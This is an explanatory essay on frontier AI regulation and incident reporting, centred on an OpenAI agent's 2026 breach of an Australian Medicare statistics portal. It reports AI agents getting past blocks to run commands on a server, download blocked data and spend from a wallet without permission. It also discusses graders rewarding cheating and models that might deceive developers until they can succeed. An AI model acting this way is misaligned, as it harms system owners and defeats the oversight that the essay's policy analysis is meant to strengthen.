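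In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one of the strongest proposals yet made for a law, and it would bind his own company. The law would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for frontier laboratories and put evaluators inside them. The government could stop training that it considered too risky. Laboratories would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei does not want a general pause in AI development.

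The proposal would go well beyond SB 53. A power to stop training is close to the approval a medicine needs. Because it would apply during development, it would avoid the argument over whether the AI Act covers accidents in the laboratory. The waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems before a model helped create something even harder to test. It would be difficult to enforce, because somebody would have to decide when a model was "much stronger" and then check how the laboratory used it internally.

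David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, in this case through rules that established companies can afford and newcomers can't. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already employs people to do much of what the plan requires, and in 2025 it published its own model law to influence legislators. Outside testing also costs roughly the same for a company of any size, so it is a greater burden for a small one.

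But the history of these laws points to a different kind of capture. Industry lobbying weakened SB 53, and Amodei's plan would restore the outside testing that legislators removed. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most newcomers. The waiting period would fall hardest on the leading laboratory, which is often Anthropic. The charge of capture would be much stronger if the final law let companies choose and pay their own evaluators, or if it restricted models that anybody can download, which compete with Anthropic's products.

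California may consider requiring third-party safety auditors at major AI companies before Congress does. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Legislators removed a milder requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so the Assure Act's final text will matter more than its first draft.

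## AI harms that online safety regulators do not see

The British, European and Australian online safety laws mainly cover content that people see, such as a fake nude picture, and regulators usually learn of a problem because someone saw it. Some serious AI harms produce no such content. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it from OpenAI 12 weeks later.

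### Why some harms produce no complaint

The illegal content duties that Ofcom enforces cover what users share or find through a search, and eSafety can only order the removal of material that already exists. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act is broader because it includes risks to public security and public health, but those risks must still stem from an online platform or search engine.

An agent that breaks into a computer system may leave traces only in the server's logs, which the owner may never check. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with building a weapon has no reason to complain, and the people in danger don't know about the conversation. A model that cheats in a laboratory's safety test may have no users yet.

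In principle, a duty to assess risks in advance doesn't depend on complaints. The Commission could ask OpenAI whether its risk assessment for ChatGPT covers dangerous instructions, but the Commission would rely heavily on OpenAI's account of private conversations.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI's researchers used an internal model to look into public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to a website where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, publishes statistics.

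When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, retrieved public and non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or patients' records.

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). His second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that the agent wrote a file to the server. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said more cautiously that there was no evidence that the agency's network had been compromised more broadly. The agent also reached three other government systems, according to Bot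 Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
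| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

As far as the published documents show, more than half of those 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew which agency to contact. It has since apologised and said it should have responded better.

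The way OpenAI gave notice probably added to the delay. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to a public mailbox for security tips, so the message may have looked like an ordinary bug report. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of mailbox.

OpenAI was also slow to notice its agent's break-in at Hugging Face, though this one became public much sooner. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* reports that OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned Australian organisations about AI agents in a notice about the incident on 24 July, nobody in the government knew that an agent had entered a government website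 five weeks earlier.

Ofcom, by contrast, contacted X a week after X released Grok's image-editing feature. It could act sooner because Grok posted its pictures in public, while the evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records and a server's files. Once Albanese's office knew about the breach, it also acted quickly, announcing a taskforce in five days.

### Which authorities could act

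eSafety's powers were of little use here, because the Medicare agent had produced no harmful material and was not a service that Australians used. Even the duty of care that Australia passed in November would probably not cover an American laboratory's internal research model.

The Australian Signals Directorate could investigate the breach and help secure the portal, but it doesn't regulate AI companies. Australia's AI Safety Institute had no power to penalise them either. Privacy law was of little use, because it protects personal information and the agent seems to have taken none.

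The remaining option was to involve the police. Under Australia's Criminal Code, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI's researchers had asked for research on medical spending, and a model's intentions don't count as a person's. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese sought advice on whether to refer the case to the police, but that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked whether this was because OpenAI had broken no law, Albanese didn't answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

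Authorities elsewhere had more evidence in the case of Hugging Face, because the private company had its own evidence of the attack. Fifteen American states demanded that evidence about the attack be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

### What Australia proposed afterwards

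On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. It did not publish the review itself, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the recommendations.

Recommendation 3 of Australia's AI review is only that the government "consider" compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's wishes). As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, this creates no duty and sets no start date. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) overstated the recommendation when it reported that the review had called for mandatory reporting of cyber incidents.

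The Australian government wants an AI safety regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, breaking security rules or refusing independent checks of their models. The rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

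Two of the recommendations are in tension. Recommendation 8 proposes a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply to a company that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. This would fix the problem with intent, but a company that might face prosecution has a reason to disclose as little as possible. Recommendation 4 is meant to increase openness by protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use information that companies volunteer about cyberattacks. The bill could accommodate both recommendations if it protected prompt reports and punished concealment, but the government hasn't said how it will distinguish the two.

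### Compulsory incident reporting

The EU and California already require frontier AI labs to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its Code of Practice adds deadlines.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Nearly the same as California |
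| Who receives the report | The AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Would it cover a breach like Medicare's? | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | No | Probably not |

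The Medicare breach falls outside California's definition because it hurt nobody and was far from a catastrophe. The European Code fits it better, although lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers accidents during research. If the Code did apply, OpenAI would have had five days to report the breach after becoming aware of it. The report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

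Even then, OpenAI would have owed the report to European authorities, not to Australia. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach also would not have covered the 54 days before OpenAI documented this one, and it could reward a company for not looking. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to monitor what their models do. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

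Both the European and Californian rules cover near misses poorly. The Next Web notes that the European Code excludes misalignment that causes no security incident and no measurable harm. California's rules cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The laboratory is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and few laboratories will be eager to conclude that it has.

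### The cases that OpenAI published

OpenAI has voluntarily published incidents that online safety laws might not have required it to report. After reports of more agents misbehaving on the internet, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*). OpenAI released the first six reports under its new framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October, its disclosures page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

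Most of the 19 happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its access. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, which happened on 26 June and which OpenAI discovered in September, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

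The reports are useful because they describe the models' reasoning and OpenAI's changes. OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. The last change suggests that it did not monitor all of this traffic before.

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and how to rate them, so outsiders can't tell whether 19 cases are most of the total or a small part. A laboratory that publishes nothing may look safer than OpenAI even if it has had more incidents. Compulsory reporting would remove that advantage, provided every laboratory also had to look for incidents.

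### When the first incident could be irreversible

Enforcement after an incident works only if society survives and can still learn from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error can't work for risks of human extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the error. The argument also applies to lesser disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. Survivors could pass better laws, but these would not undo the deaths. Smaller harms can also be irreversible. For example, if somebody steals a model and copies it widely, regulators cannot recall it.

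The images Grok generated did lasting harm to the people in them, but regulators and legislators could still act after the scandal to protect others. If an AI lab's first serious failure involving biological weapons killed a million people, an investigation opened a week later would be quick for a regulator but far too late to prevent those deaths.

Aviation offers a precedent for collecting reports of incidents that regulators might not otherwise see. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood a similar instruction and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States then set up a national reporting system, which NASA has run since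 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report within ten days.

On this view, less harmful incidents may give warning before the first disaster. The Medicare breach supports this view. An agent that ignores a refusal on a statistics website might do the same at a hospital or a power company, and OpenAI could correct the behaviour after an incident that did little damage.

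How much this helps depends on what share of its near misses a laboratory notices. In an invented example, one failure in a thousand causes a disaster, and the laboratory can fix the cause after noticing five harmless failures. If it notices half of all failures, the chance of a disaster before the fix is about 1%. If it notices one in a hundred, the chance is nearly 40%. At ten failures a week, a laboratory that notices half of them but then waits 12 weeks to act, about as long as Australia waited for OpenAI's email, raises the chance from 1% to about 12%.

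AI also differs from aviation in ways that weaken the reply. An unnoticed near miss can make a model worse, whereas it doesn't train an aircraft to fly less safely. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the model and makes such cheating more likely. OpenAI's automated grader had marked some of the hospital data model's responses correct. Models also change much faster than aircraft. By the time OpenAI described the cryptocurrency payment, a newer flagship model had replaced the family of models involved.

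Not every disaster is preceded by milder versions. A model capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it had a good chance of succeeding, so its clean record would be misleading. For dangerous technical help, the near misses would be private conversations that led to no harm, which a laboratory could find only by searching. The aviation reply is therefore strong for clumsy break-ins, weaker for weapons and weakest for deliberate deception.

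Where the reply holds, laboratories would have to monitor models during training and internal use as closely as after release, keep the records, and find failures within days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already has sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents, but a near miss may not count as critical. Laboratories would also have to share near misses with competitors, which United could not do in 1974, and protect employees who report them.

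The hardest step for AI companies would be to stop using a model until they had fixed the fault, even if a rival was about to overtake them. Airlines don't make that decision alone, because a regulator can ground their aircraft. Regulators also approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, so aviation's reporting system was never a substitute for advance checks.
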